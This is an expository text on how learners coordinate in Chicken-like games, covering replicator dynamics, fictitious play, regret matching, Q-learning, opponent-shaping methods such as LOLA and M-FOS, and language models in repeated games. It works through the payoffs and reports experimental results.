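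In one experiment, pairs of people played a game in which two drivers each choose between a freeway and a side road. Both get 0 if they share the freeway, and both lose 200 if they share the side road. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the other loses 100. The freeway is better whatever the other driver does, so this isn't Chicken, but a pair that takes turns on the freeway averages 100 each per round. Of 24 pairs who played at least 300 rounds, 17 settled into lasting turn-taking, usually after a long spell of sharing the freeway. The experimenters had told them that varying their decisions could earn everyone 100 per round, so people without the hint might do worse.

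Most pairs discovered turn-taking by chance. If one player switches roads in a fraction *r*₁ of rounds and the other in a fraction *r*₂, they swap roles by accident once every 2/(*r*₁*r*₂) rounds on average. That is every 50 rounds if each switches a fifth of the time, but every 800 rounds, longer than the experiment, if each switches a twentieth of the time. Players who rarely switched therefore never found out that they could take turns. People who had learned to alternate in pairs quickly began alternating when two pairs were combined into a group of four.

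### When successful strategies spread

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, has no foresight at all. A strategy's share of a population simply grows when it earns more than the average. Suppose a share *p* of drivers Dare in the running game. Daring earns 7(1 − *p*) on average and yielding earns 4 − 2*p*, so the difference is

7(1 − *p*) − (4 − 2*p*) = 3 − 5*p*,

and *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(3 − 5*p*). Below 3/5, Daring pays better and spreads. Above 3/5, it pays worse and shrinks. A single population thus moves to the mixed equilibrium from any starting mixture and stays there, with crashes in 36% of meetings.

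The result changes if northern drivers meet only southern drivers, and each side learns only from its own members. Let *p* be the share of Darers in the north and *q* the share in the south. The advantage of Daring is 3 − 5*q* for a northerner and 3 − 5*p* for a southerner. If the north starts with a larger share of Darers, northerners have the larger advantage, and the gap between the sides widens until every northerner Dares and every southerner Yields. The two sides reach the 3/5 mixture only if their shares start exactly equal, and even then the slightest disturbance moves them away from it.

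In the unequal game, where the row player's win is worth 10, the row side's advantage from Daring is 6 − 8*q* and the column side's is 3 − 5*p*. When the shares are equal, the row side's advantage is larger by 3 − 3*p*, which is positive as long as anybody Yields. The row side therefore always wins from an equal start, as risk dominance predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to individual learners that gradually adjust their probability of Daring toward whichever action has the higher payoff. Two separate learners behave like the two populations, and one ends up giving way. But if a developer trains a single policy by having it play against itself, and the policy cannot tell which end of the bridge it is on, both drivers change together. Its probability of Daring then moves to 3/5, and the two copies keep crashing.

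### When players count past moves

In fictitious play, each player tracks how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities and picks the best reply. In the running example, a player Dares when it estimates the other's probability of Daring to be below 3/5 and yields when the estimate is above 3/5.

Players need some imagined observations to form an estimate in the first round. Suppose each driver starts as if they had already seen the other Dare 0.5 times and yield 0.5 times. The table shows their first six rounds.

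| Round | Dares counted | Yields counted | Estimated chance that the other Dares | Both drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Dare |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | Yield |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | Dare |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% | Yield |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | Dare |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 58.3% | Dare |

From the sixth round on, the five-round pattern repeats. Both players Dare in three rounds out of five, so their estimates approach 3/5 and each appears to have learned the mixed equilibrium. But they always make the same move. They crash in 60% of rounds and both yield in 40%, for an average payoff of 1.6 each. In the mixed equilibrium they would get 2.8, and even a player who always yielded to a constant Darer would get 2. They do worse because each treats the other's moves as independent draws and never notices that they match its own.

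A small difference in starting beliefs does not always stop the crashes. If one driver starts with 0.55 imaginary Dares instead of 0.5, the two still stay in step forever. But if one driver yields by mistake just once while the other Dares, their counts diverge. Within two rounds the crashes stop, and the drivers reach a pure equilibrium that each further round reinforces. The driver who made the mistake yields from then on, whereas a driver who Dares by mistake while the other yields wins from then on.

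### When players respond to regret

Regret matching asks a player to look back and consider what a different action would have earned. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, describe the version that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. Suppose the row player Dared in the last round. The player takes all past rounds in which they Dared, works out how much more yielding would have earned in them, and divides the sum by the number of rounds played so far. In the running game the result is

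*R* = 2*f*(D,D) − 3*f*(D,Y),

where *f*(D,D) is the share of rounds that ended in a crash and *f*(D,Y) the share in which only the row player Dared. Yielding would have gained 2 in each crash and lost 3 in each win. The player switches to yielding in the next round with probability *R*/μ if *R* is positive, and otherwise Dares again. The constant μ sets how slowly the player reacts, and must be large enough that there is always some chance of staying put. The rule for a player who has just yielded is the same, with *R* = 3*f*(Y,Y) − 2*f*(Y,D).

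Suppose the row player has crashed four times and won twice in ten rounds. Then *R* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and with μ = 4 the player switches with probability 5%.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players follow this rule, the record of their play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. This is plausible because *R* is zero or less exactly when 3*f*(D,Y) ≥ 2*f*(D,D), which is the obedience condition for a player who receives the signal Dare, with shares of past rounds in place of the device's probabilities. If no player has any regret, then a signalling device that produced the same shares of outcomes would give everyone reason to obey. The players don't need such a device, because their common history links their moves.

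This rules out the fictitious players' pattern, in which a player who has just Dared would have a regret of 1.2, but it rules out few other bad outcomes. The set of correlated equilibria contains the fair coin, but also the coin that favours one driver nine times in ten, both pure equilibria, the mixed one, and even the device that makes both players crash in 43% of rounds. Regret compares a player's payoff only with what that player could have had against the same moves by the other. It doesn't measure what the other player gets, or what both could gain by changing together. A driver who yields every day to one who always Dares has no regret, since Daring would have meant a crash.

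Friedman and colleagues simulated the rule in a Chicken game that pays each player 100 if both Dare and crash, and 500 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 200 and the other gets 600. Across 500 simulated pairs, after 50 rounds of random play, exactly one player Dared in 96% of the remaining 450 rounds. Most pairs settled on one of the two pure equilibria, so they rarely crashed but split the payoffs unequally.

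Both players yielded more often in another version, where each knew less and compared only the average payoffs its own two actions had earned. Both yielded in 41% of rounds, and in over half with other ways of responding to regret. A likely reason is that a player who gets 500 from yielding compares it with an average of about 350 from Daring in the random rounds, and never calculates that Daring against its present partner would earn 600.

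### What people do with the same information

In the experiment, 136 people played this Chicken game in pairs, with each person playing 50 rounds with each of eight partners. The screen showed two bars to help players choose. For some people, the bars showed what the other action would have earned in the same rounds, and for others, what each action had earned on average so far. People in the low-information groups did not know the other player's payoffs. Besides the bars, people in the high-information groups could see their own payoff table and the other player's past actions and payoffs. The table shows play in the last 30 rounds with each partner.

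| Information | Bars show | Crash | One Dares, one Yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | what the other action would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Low | average earned by each action | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| High | what the other action would have earned | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| High | average earned by each action | 23% | 34% | 44% |

The first group closely resembles the simulations. Most of its pairs ended at or near one of the pure equilibria, with one person earning about 600 a round and the other about 200. Pairs in which people could see each other's moves more often had both people yield in the same round. This happened too often to be a correlated equilibrium of the single game, but it can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, where people who see each other's moves can reward and punish them.

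They also crashed more. Based on the shares in the table, average earnings were roughly 375 to 410 points in all four groups, which is better than the mixed equilibrium (350) but worse than the three-card hat (433). More information made outcomes fairer but didn't raise average earnings much.

### Learners that count future rewards

None of the rules so far can aim at taking turns, because none of them considers how today's choice will affect later rounds. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, can. The learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in situation *s*′, it makes the update

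*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where the maximum is over the actions available next, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the situation includes who won the last round, the learner can come to Dare after yielding and yield after Daring.

Q-learners that can represent taking turns may still not learn to do it. Each learner treats its partner as part of the environment, and yielding is the best response to a partner that always Dares, however patient the learner is. Once a pair has settled into domination, neither learner gains by changing its own behavior. Whether they learn to take turns depends on what they happen to try before they settle.

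*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) studies repeated play in Battle of the Exes, a form of Battle of the Sexes in which two players choose between a large and a small reward and get nothing if they pick the same one. In results that were still in progress, the learners could always reach turn-taking with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. People playing the same game needed about 25 rounds.

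The learners began taking turns sooner when they were penalized for falling behind. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla subtracted from each reward half the amount by which the partner had earned more over the last two rounds. Strict turn-taking makes the two sums equal and removes the penalty, but a dominated player is penalized every time. In the running example, a driver who always yields falls 10 behind over two rounds and values each round at 2 − 5 = −3, which is worse than crashing every day, so domination is no longer stable. However, the penalty can also lead both players to refuse to yield. Some simulated pairs kept colliding until the end, although more training might have stopped this.

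In a second version, the players could change direction on their way to the rewards. People take turns more readily here because they can see what the other player is about to do. The learners without the penalty instead put off the decision by endlessly switching back and forth.

### Fair totals without turns

A pair can share its wins equally without taking turns. One driver might win every day for a year and the other every day for the next. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) argue that common measures of fairness don't distinguish this from turn-taking, and propose measures that account for the order of wins.

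With two agents, their main measure scores each pair of consecutive rounds as 1 if each agent wins once alone, 0.25 if the same agent wins both, and less if there is a collision. The final score is the average over all such pairs, so perfect turn-taking scores 1 and a permanent monopoly scores 0.25. One of the older fairness ratios divides the smallest number of wins by the largest but includes only agents that have won at least once, so a complete monopoly by one of two agents gets a perfect score.

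Papadopoulos and colleagues tested Q-learners on a game in which agents approach a jar of honey. Whoever reaches it alone gets 100, and nobody gets anything if all arrive together. With more than two agents, those in a partial tie each get a small share. The learners in the table could remember who had won the previous round.

| Agents | Alternation, Q-learners | Alternation, random play |
|---|---|---|
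| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

Trained agents took turns less than agents that moved at random. During training, alternation first rose, then fell below chance as the learners stopped experimenting. Yet with five agents, a ratio comparing total rewards was 0.962 out of 1.

For two agents, this result is weaker evidence against Q-learning than it looks. These learners met Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's conditions on discounting and learning rate, but they trained for only 1,000 rounds, about a hundredth of what those conditions require. The ten-agent learners trained for over 385,000 rounds and still fell short, so short training is less likely to explain their failure. The honey game also gives agents less reason to yield than Chicken does. An agent that gives way gets nothing, the same as in a full collision, whereas a driver in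 Chicken does better by yielding alone than by crashing.

### Learners that try to bully

A more sophisticated learner can test whether its partner will give way. S++, an algorithm from the computer scientist Jacob Crandall's work on repeated games, chooses among ready-made strategies, some of which try to lead the partner while others follow. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, had S++ play a version of Chicken in which each player got 0 if they crashed and 0.84 if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 0.33 and the other got 1.

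Two S++ agents spend the first rounds trying to bully each other. Once each finds that the other won't give in, they learn to yield together, though this sometimes takes 50 rounds. Yielding together is the best equal outcome in this game, since taking turns would average 0.67. For two drivers at a real bridge, however, the early rounds might be fatal.

In the same study, 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four repeated games of 50 to 57 rounds against each other and against algorithms. Pairs of S++ agents earned more over all four games than pairs of people did. The people's average payoffs did not consistently rise with experience. The advantage of S++ was less clear in Chicken, because the bullying took up so much of the 50 rounds.

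Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated a cruder kind of bully. This agent works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then chooses the action with the highest payoff, assuming the opponent replies that way. In Chicken, the opponent's best reply to Dare is to yield, so the agent Dares. It does well against learners, which adapt and give way. Two such agents crash in every round because neither adapts.

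In that study, Waldner and colleagues mainly examined loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. No people took part, but two of the three types of agent were meant to represent them. One was the bully, which stood for a person who knows the payoffs from the start, and the other was a Q-learner. Both weighed outcomes according to prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. The third type, also a Q-learner, maximised average reward. In their Chicken game, each player got −10 in a crash, 1 for winning, −1 for yielding alone and 0 if both yielded.

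In the simulations, neither the loss-averse learners nor the others had a clear advantage, although the loss-averse ones might be expected to give way and lose. Without memory, most pairs moved towards a pure equilibrium. With a memory of the last two rounds, each agent in many pairs instead yielded in about 60% or 80% of rounds, and pairs had an average payoff close to 0 in most settings. Two agents that each yielded 60% of the time independently would crash in 16% of rounds and average −1.6, so the learners had probably used their memory to avoid Daring together. It is harder to tell whether they took turns, because taking turns and mutual yielding both average exactly 0 in this game.

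### Language models over many rounds

A language model doesn't need thousands of rounds to learn, because it can use the history of play in its prompt and descriptions of turn-taking from its training text. Early models still failed to take turns. In 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, even when its partner alternated. It did better when they asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own.

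That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games of five to twenty rounds each. The models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and saw the full history of play. Their coordination rates were all between 0.62 and 0.85. Modern models thus coordinate fairly well and at similar levels, but because the rate combines several games, it does not show whether they share the better outcome or one model keeps giving way.

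The models differed far more in how often they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also differed in how they played the last round of ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

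We can't infer from this how the same models would end a game of Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing to cooperate in the last round is best whatever the other player does. In Chicken, two models that both refuse to yield in the last round crash, so each would have to work out which of them should yield. A model that plans for the last round could reserve that round for a final turn, but only if its partner has the same plan.

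A partner's behavior may also change when its developer replaces it with a newer model. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that had settled into a pattern with one of the older models might find that the newer one no longer followed it.

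## What happens when each learner tries to steer the other's learning?

Most simple learners ignore that their partner is learning too. A driver who notices that the other driver is learning can instead Dare every morning until the other learns to wait. Researchers call this opponent shaping, meaning learning that accounts for how one's own actions change what the other agent learns.

### One update in Chicken

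Let *p* be the row player's probability of Daring in the running game and *q* the column player's. The row player's average payoff is then *V*₁ = 4 + 3*p* − 2*q* − 5*pq*, and the column player's, *V*₂, is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. A naive learner is the gradual kind from the previous section, which treats the other player's probability as fixed. Its update is

*p* ← *p* + α ∂*V*₁(*p*, *q*)/∂*p*

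As before, α is the learning rate. The slope ∂*V*₁/∂*p* is the rate at which the payoff rises with *p*, and it equals the advantage of Daring, 3 − 5*q*.

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, is the best-known shaping method. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. It assumes that the other player is a naive learner about to take a step Δ*q*, and it looks for the direction that will pay best after that step. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, give an update that in this notation is

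*p* ← *p* + α ∂*V*₁(*p*, *q* + Δ*q*)/∂*p*, where Δ*q* = η ∂*V*₂(*p*, *q*)/∂*q*.

The number η is the learning rate that the row player assumes for the column player. In the running game Δ*q* is η(3 − 5*p*), and the slope has three parts:

- the naive slope, 3 − 5*q*
- a correction for where the column player is heading, −5η(3 − 5*p*)
- a steering term, 5η(2 + 5*p*)

The steering term is always positive because when the row player dares more often, the column player's next step becomes less aggressive, which benefits the row player.

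Suppose both players start at the mixed equilibrium and both rates are 0.1. The three parts then add up to 2.5 + 5(*p* − *q*). The table tracks a LOLA player against a naive learner, then two LOLA players against each other.

| Updates | LOLA player Dares | Naive partner Dares | Each of two LOLA players Dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| 2 | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
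| 3 | 100% | 27.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At first, the naive learner has no reason to change its strategy, because both its actions give it the same payoff. Once the LOLA player Dares more often, yielding gives the naive learner a higher payoff, and after five updates it never Dares. The LOLA player then gets 7 in every round.

Two LOLA players crash in every round from the second update on. At that point the naive slope is −2, which on its own would make each player back off. But the correction adds 1 and the steering term adds 3.5, so the total is 2.5 and both keep Daring. Each player expects the other to cut its Daring by 20 percentage points at the next update, but this never happens because each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. If each assumed that the other's learning rate was below about 0.044, the naive slope would outweigh the other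 two terms and both would back away from a certain crash.

### Head-to-head results

Lu and colleagues trained several kinds of learner against each other for 100 updates, starting from random policies. In their Chicken game, each player gets −100 if they crash and 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3.

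The paper also introduced M-FOS, a method that doesn't use a formula for how its opponent learns. An outer learner sees the policies both players used in the last episode and chooses a new policy for the next one. It learns by trial and error which sequences of policies earn the most over all 100 episodes.

| Pair | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.00 each | −1.98 each |
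| LOLA and naive | 0.94 and −0.97 | −1.30 and −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −85.96 each | −1.09 each |
| M-FOS and naive | 0.97 and −1.03 | −0.51 and −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 and 0.87 | −0.73 and −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −0.01 each | −1.01 each |

The two players' payoffs in this Chicken game add up to zero unless they crash, so the LOLA pair's score of −85.96 each means they crashed about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues observed that, against most random policies, LOLA Dares with high probability after a single update.

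That early start also explains why M-FOS, which otherwise does well, loses to LOLA in Chicken. The two agents are in effect in a commitment race. M-FOS begins with a random policy, and LOLA is already Daring by the time M-FOS can choose one. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy too, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents almost never crash. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, an idea taken from Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. The agents' score of about 0 doesn't show whether they shared the wins, because it would also average 0 if both yielded or if a randomly chosen agent dominated. Lu and colleagues didn't report a score for two M-FOS agents that both choose their opening, the pairing most like two drivers who both try to commit early.

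### Agents that can read each other

LOLA needs to know the other player's policy and payoffs. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) went further by letting each agent predict how the other would act against it and respond to that prediction. Two agents that only predicted each other would never reach a decision, so each had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand.

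The agents updated their policies after each game of Chicken. An agent gets 30 if both yield, 40 if only the other yields, 0 if only it yields, and −30 if they crash. All the agents had a true learning rate of 1 and differed only in the rate each assumed for the other. The table shows the average payoff of a LOLA agent after 1,000 updates.

| Agent assumes | Partner assumes 1 | Partner assumes 3 | Partner assumes 10 | Partner assumes 30 |
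|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Against every partner, an agent does best, or within the margin of error of the best, by assuming a rate of 3. An agent that assumes a higher rate is in effect looking several of its partner's steps ahead. This helps up to a point, but the partner soon changes direction, so a forecast too far ahead is wrong. Agents that assumed a rate of 10 or 30 gave way almost completely to those that assumed 1 or 3.

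Designers who know this will both choose an assumed rate of 3, and their agents will then average 21.2. That is only 1.2 more than two naive learners, who average 20 because one of them always gives way, and it is well below the 30 that each agent would get if both yielded. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation also gives each agent 30, two agents that assume a rate of 3 average 29.8.

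In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate when they predicted that the other would cooperate. In one of the Chicken examples, however, the winning agent learned to stop predicting and to Dare regardless, which amounts to commitment in Schelling's sense.

### Correcting the formula

Alistair Letcher and colleagues proposed stable opponent shaping (SOS) in 2018 to limit the steering in LOLA. SOS multiplies the steering term by a factor between 0 and 1, which is as large as possible without turning the update against the combined direction of the other two terms. The factor also fades to zero wherever the naive slope does, so steering cannot push two players away from a point where neither would move by following its own slope.

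This repair works in the running game when the assumed rate is 0.1. For two players who always crash, the naive slope of −2 and the correction of 1 add up to −1, so SOS makes both back off. But the correction grows with the assumed rate. At rates above 0.2, the correction outweighs the naive slope, and two SOS players keep Daring because each expects the other to stop.

Hutter found this failure in simulation. The original versions of LOLA and SOS approximate the effect of the other player's step with a straight line, which is accurate only for small steps. At a high assumed rate, both versions led to crashes. With an exact calculation, SOS did no better than naive learning, and one agent always gave way. Exact LOLA did better at some intermediate rates, where both agents yielding became the most likely outcome.

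The benefit of SOS also depends on both sides using it. Hutter tested the two methods in the "tandem game", in which each player gains by raising their own number but both lose if the sum of the two numbers moves away from zero. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. A designer who cares only about their own agent would choose LOLA whichever method the rival chose.

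Another suspicion was that LOLA goes wrong because its picture of the other player is false. A LOLA agent could assume that its partner is also a LOLA agent, but that partner would then need the same assumption, and so on without end. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, avoid the regress by training a pair of neural networks to produce both players' updates, *f*₁ and *f*₂, until they satisfy

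*f*₁ = α ∂*V*₁(*p*, *q* + *f*₂)/∂*p* and *f*₂ = α ∂*V*₂(*p* + *f*₁, *q*)/∂*q*.

Each player then responds to the step that the other will actually take. In the running game with α = 0.1, one solution is *f*₁ = 1/3 + *p* − *q*, and *f*₂ is its mirror image. From the mixed equilibrium, both players raise their probability of Daring by 33 percentage points, from 60% to 93%, while two LOLA players raise theirs by only 25 points. The consistent players Dare more even though they forecast each other perfectly, because each still expects its own Daring to make the other Dare less.

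Willi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by proving that consistent updates can still fail to preserve the stable outcomes of the tandem game. They concluded that shaping remains "arrogant" even when it is consistent. COLA did avoid crashes when they tested it in Chicken with Lu and colleagues' payoffs. At high assumed learning rates, COLA agents yielded, while agents using linear approximations of LOLA and SOS crashed. But agents using exact LOLA also yielded, even though they modelled each other incorrectly, so the exact calculation may have mattered more than the consistency.

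### Shaping from observed play

Drivers at a bridge can't inspect each other's learning rules. LOQA, which Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, introduced, needs much less information. It assumes that the other player is a Q-learner that takes better-paying actions more often, according to the formula

probability of Daring = *e*^*Q*(Dare) / (*e*^*Q*(Dare) + *e*^*Q*(Yield)).

A LOQA agent can estimate these values from observed play and then adjust its own policy to change them. In the running game, if the row player Dares half the time, the column player expects 3.5 from Daring and 3 from yielding, so it Dares 62% of the time. If the row player always Dares, those values fall to 0 and 2, and the column player Dares only 12% of the time. The row player's average payoff then rises from 2.7 to 6.2, as long as the column player's choices fit the formula.

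Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where its agents learned to reciprocate cooperation, but they did not test it in Chicken. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) ran a simplified LOQA in Chicken against learners that differed in how they predict their opponent. The current version of their paper, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, is much more recent than the original and acknowledges a 2026 grant. In their game, each player loses 4 in a crash and gets 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that player loses 2 and the other gains 1.

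| LOQA's opponent | Result | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| makes no prediction | opponent yields | −2 |
| predicts from the frequency of past actions | opponent yields | −2 |
| expects LOQA to adapt and give way | both keep Daring | −4 |
| keeps several models and trusts whichever predicts best | opponent yields | −2 |

The learner in the third row had beaten an older adaptive algorithm in the same game by expecting it to concede. Against LOQA, which never concedes, the same expectation led to permanent crashes. Only one of the two learners was a LOQA agent, but each was trying to make the other give way. Gallego and colleagues found the same pattern with POLA, another successor to LOLA.

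The learner in the last row avoids the crash because it checks its forecasts. When its opponent keeps Daring, it gives more weight to the model that predicts this and then yields, which lets the bully win. M-FOS is the other fix that worked between two copies of itself, but as Gallego and colleagues point out, it must train against many opponents from start to finish in a simulator that can be reset. An agent that meets one unknown opponent once can't train this way.

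### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) extended shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapting the approach of M-FOS to Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. Two copies of the model played Chicken in episodes of 20 rounds, answering with a single letter for each move. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the last round and updated its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred. It updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its own play affected four or five of its partner's updates.

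When both copies were naive, each run settled on one of the two pure equilibria, so neither side had a reliable advantage. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper could steer its partner into an outcome the shaper could exploit, through play alone and without access to the partner's parameters. In a Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping improved both agents' results.

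The core Chicken experiments pair a shaper with a naive learner, so they show that one language model can bully another during training but don't test two models each trying to shape the other. The model is also far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents. The method works on a partner that keeps updating its parameters, which many deployed models don't do between conversations, although records of their play could still influence the next version if a developer trains on them.

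### Does shaping reward bullying?

In Chicken the charge is largely right. Suppose two designers each choose between naive learning and LOLA, and receive the scores that Lu and colleagues measured. If only one uses LOLA, that designer scores 0.94 and the other scores −0.97. If both choose naive learning, each scores 0, and if both choose LOLA, each scores −85.96. The choice of algorithm is therefore itself a game of Chicken, like the choice of whether to commit or which norm to insist on.

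In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same choice turns out well for both designers. LOLA scores better than naive learning whether the partner is naive (−1.30 versus −1.98) or uses LOLA (−1.09 versus −1.52), so both choose it, and their agents cooperate most of the time.

The games differ in what a shaper must do to get its way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shaper wants its partner to cooperate, but the partner does better in any single round by defecting, so the shaper has to make cooperation worthwhile by returning it and has to defect when the partner defects. If both players follow this policy, they cooperate. In Chicken, a shaper wants its partner to yield, and the threat of a crash already makes yielding worthwhile for a partner who expects the shaper to Dare. The shaper doesn't have to offer anything in return, and at most one of the two players can succeed.

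Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depends on memory or some other way of responding to what the partner does. Without either, a LOLA player would raise its probability of defecting at every update, as a naive learner would. Shaping can also lead to unfair results in this game. Naive learners scored −2.14 against M-FOS, worse than the −2 from constant mutual defection, because M-FOS rewarded their cooperation for a while and then exploited it.

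Shaping can also protect the weaker side. In Hutter's example, a player can accept or reject an offer of $2 out of $10, and rejecting it leaves both players with nothing. A naive learner always moves towards accepting, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA player sometimes moves towards rejecting, because a proposer who expects rejection will learn to offer $5. At high assumed rates, COLA was the only method Willi and colleagues tested that consistently reached the even split.

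Memory may make shaping less destructive in Chicken as well. When Hutter replaced mutual prediction with a repeated game in which agents remembered the last round, both agents yielded more often over a wide range of assumed rates. In that game, mutual yielding gives each player 30, while taking turns would average 20. Taking turns is also no better than mutual yielding in the Chicken games of Lu and colleagues and Gallego and colleagues. These experiments therefore don't show whether shapers could teach each other to take turns in a game like the running example, where taking turns gives a higher average payoff.

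## Can agents with no shared history and no communication coordinate?

Two self-driving cars from different companies reach opposite ends of the single-lane bridge at the same moment. They have never met, have no radio link, and won't meet again. Each can base its choice only on the payoffs and what it can see from its end.

### Why identical players need chance or a visible difference

Two agents that run the same program and have the same information use the same strategy. Their actions may still differ by chance, but the program can't determine which car gives way unless the cars can detect some difference between them, such as which end of the bridge each is on.

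Separately built cars may happen to differ in ways that determine which one yields, for instance if one company's cars drive more cautiously. But if a designer knows nothing about the other car, any reason to choose Dare is an equally good reason for the other designer to choose it.

Suppose both players in the running game Dare with the same probability *p*. Each then expects

4 + *p* − 5*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 0.1, where it is 4.05. The players crash in 1% of meetings, both yield in 81%, and split the roles in 18%. This is barely better than always yielding and well below the 4.5 that a shared coin would give them.

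Two selfish players would not keep to this strategy. Against a partner who Dares 10% of the time, Daring earns 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 on average and yielding earns 3.8. A player who Dares every time leaves a partner who keeps to the strategy with 1.8, and if both Dare every time, they always crash. The only strategy both players could use without either gaining by switching is the mixed equilibrium, which earns each player 2.8 on average.

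The result is different for a team whose players pool their payoffs, so that each gets 4.5 whenever exactly one of them Dares. If each Dares 10% of the time, a player expects 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05 from Daring and 4.5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.05 from yielding, so neither gains by switching.

In a common-interest game, where both players receive the same payoff, the best strategy for them to share is always an equilibrium. If one player could raise the payoff by changing alone, both could raise it by changing slightly in the same direction, so the strategy would not have been the best. Designers of a team can therefore look for the best common strategy and trust their agents to follow it. Most research on coordination between strangers concerns teams, but designers can't rely on this approach in Chicken, where the players' interests conflict.

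### Focal points

Cars at opposite ends of a bridge usually differ in some visible way, which can make one outcome stand out. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* introduced the idea of a focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, describe a focal point as the way to play that a game's structure suggests, together with general norms such as Pareto efficiency.

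To coordinate in Chicken, players need a cue that singles out one of them, such as the car coming uphill or the one that arrived first, and both must notice it and read it the same way. Making an action stand out doesn't help, because if both players choose it, they crash when it is Dare and both wait when it is Yield. In Battle of the Sexes, a prominent action is enough. Two people who prefer different concerts will still meet if one concert is so famous that both go there.

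In the unequal game, the payoffs distinguish the players because only the row player can win 10. One possible rule is that the player with more to gain Dares and the other yields. Another is that the player with the poorer prospects Dares. If the row player follows the first rule and the column player follows the second, both Dare, much like agents trained on different norms. If they swap rules, both yield.

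### Using the first difference as a precedent

Players who are identical when they first meet may no longer be identical when they meet again. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied repeated coordination games and gave examples in which players use precedents as focal points. Their players have identical preferences, so applying the idea to Chicken extends it beyond the games they studied.

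As in the turn-taking scheme for commuting drivers, each driver could choose at random every morning until exactly one of them Dares. If each Dares with probability one half, this takes two mornings on average. Both then know who Dared and can use this to assign roles from then on.

The drivers still have to agree on what the precedent means. It might mean that the driver who went first always goes first, or that the two take turns. Suppose one driver believes in permanent roles and the other in taking turns. If the believer in permanent roles goes first on the first morning, both Dare on the second and crash. If the believer in turns goes first, both yield on the second morning.

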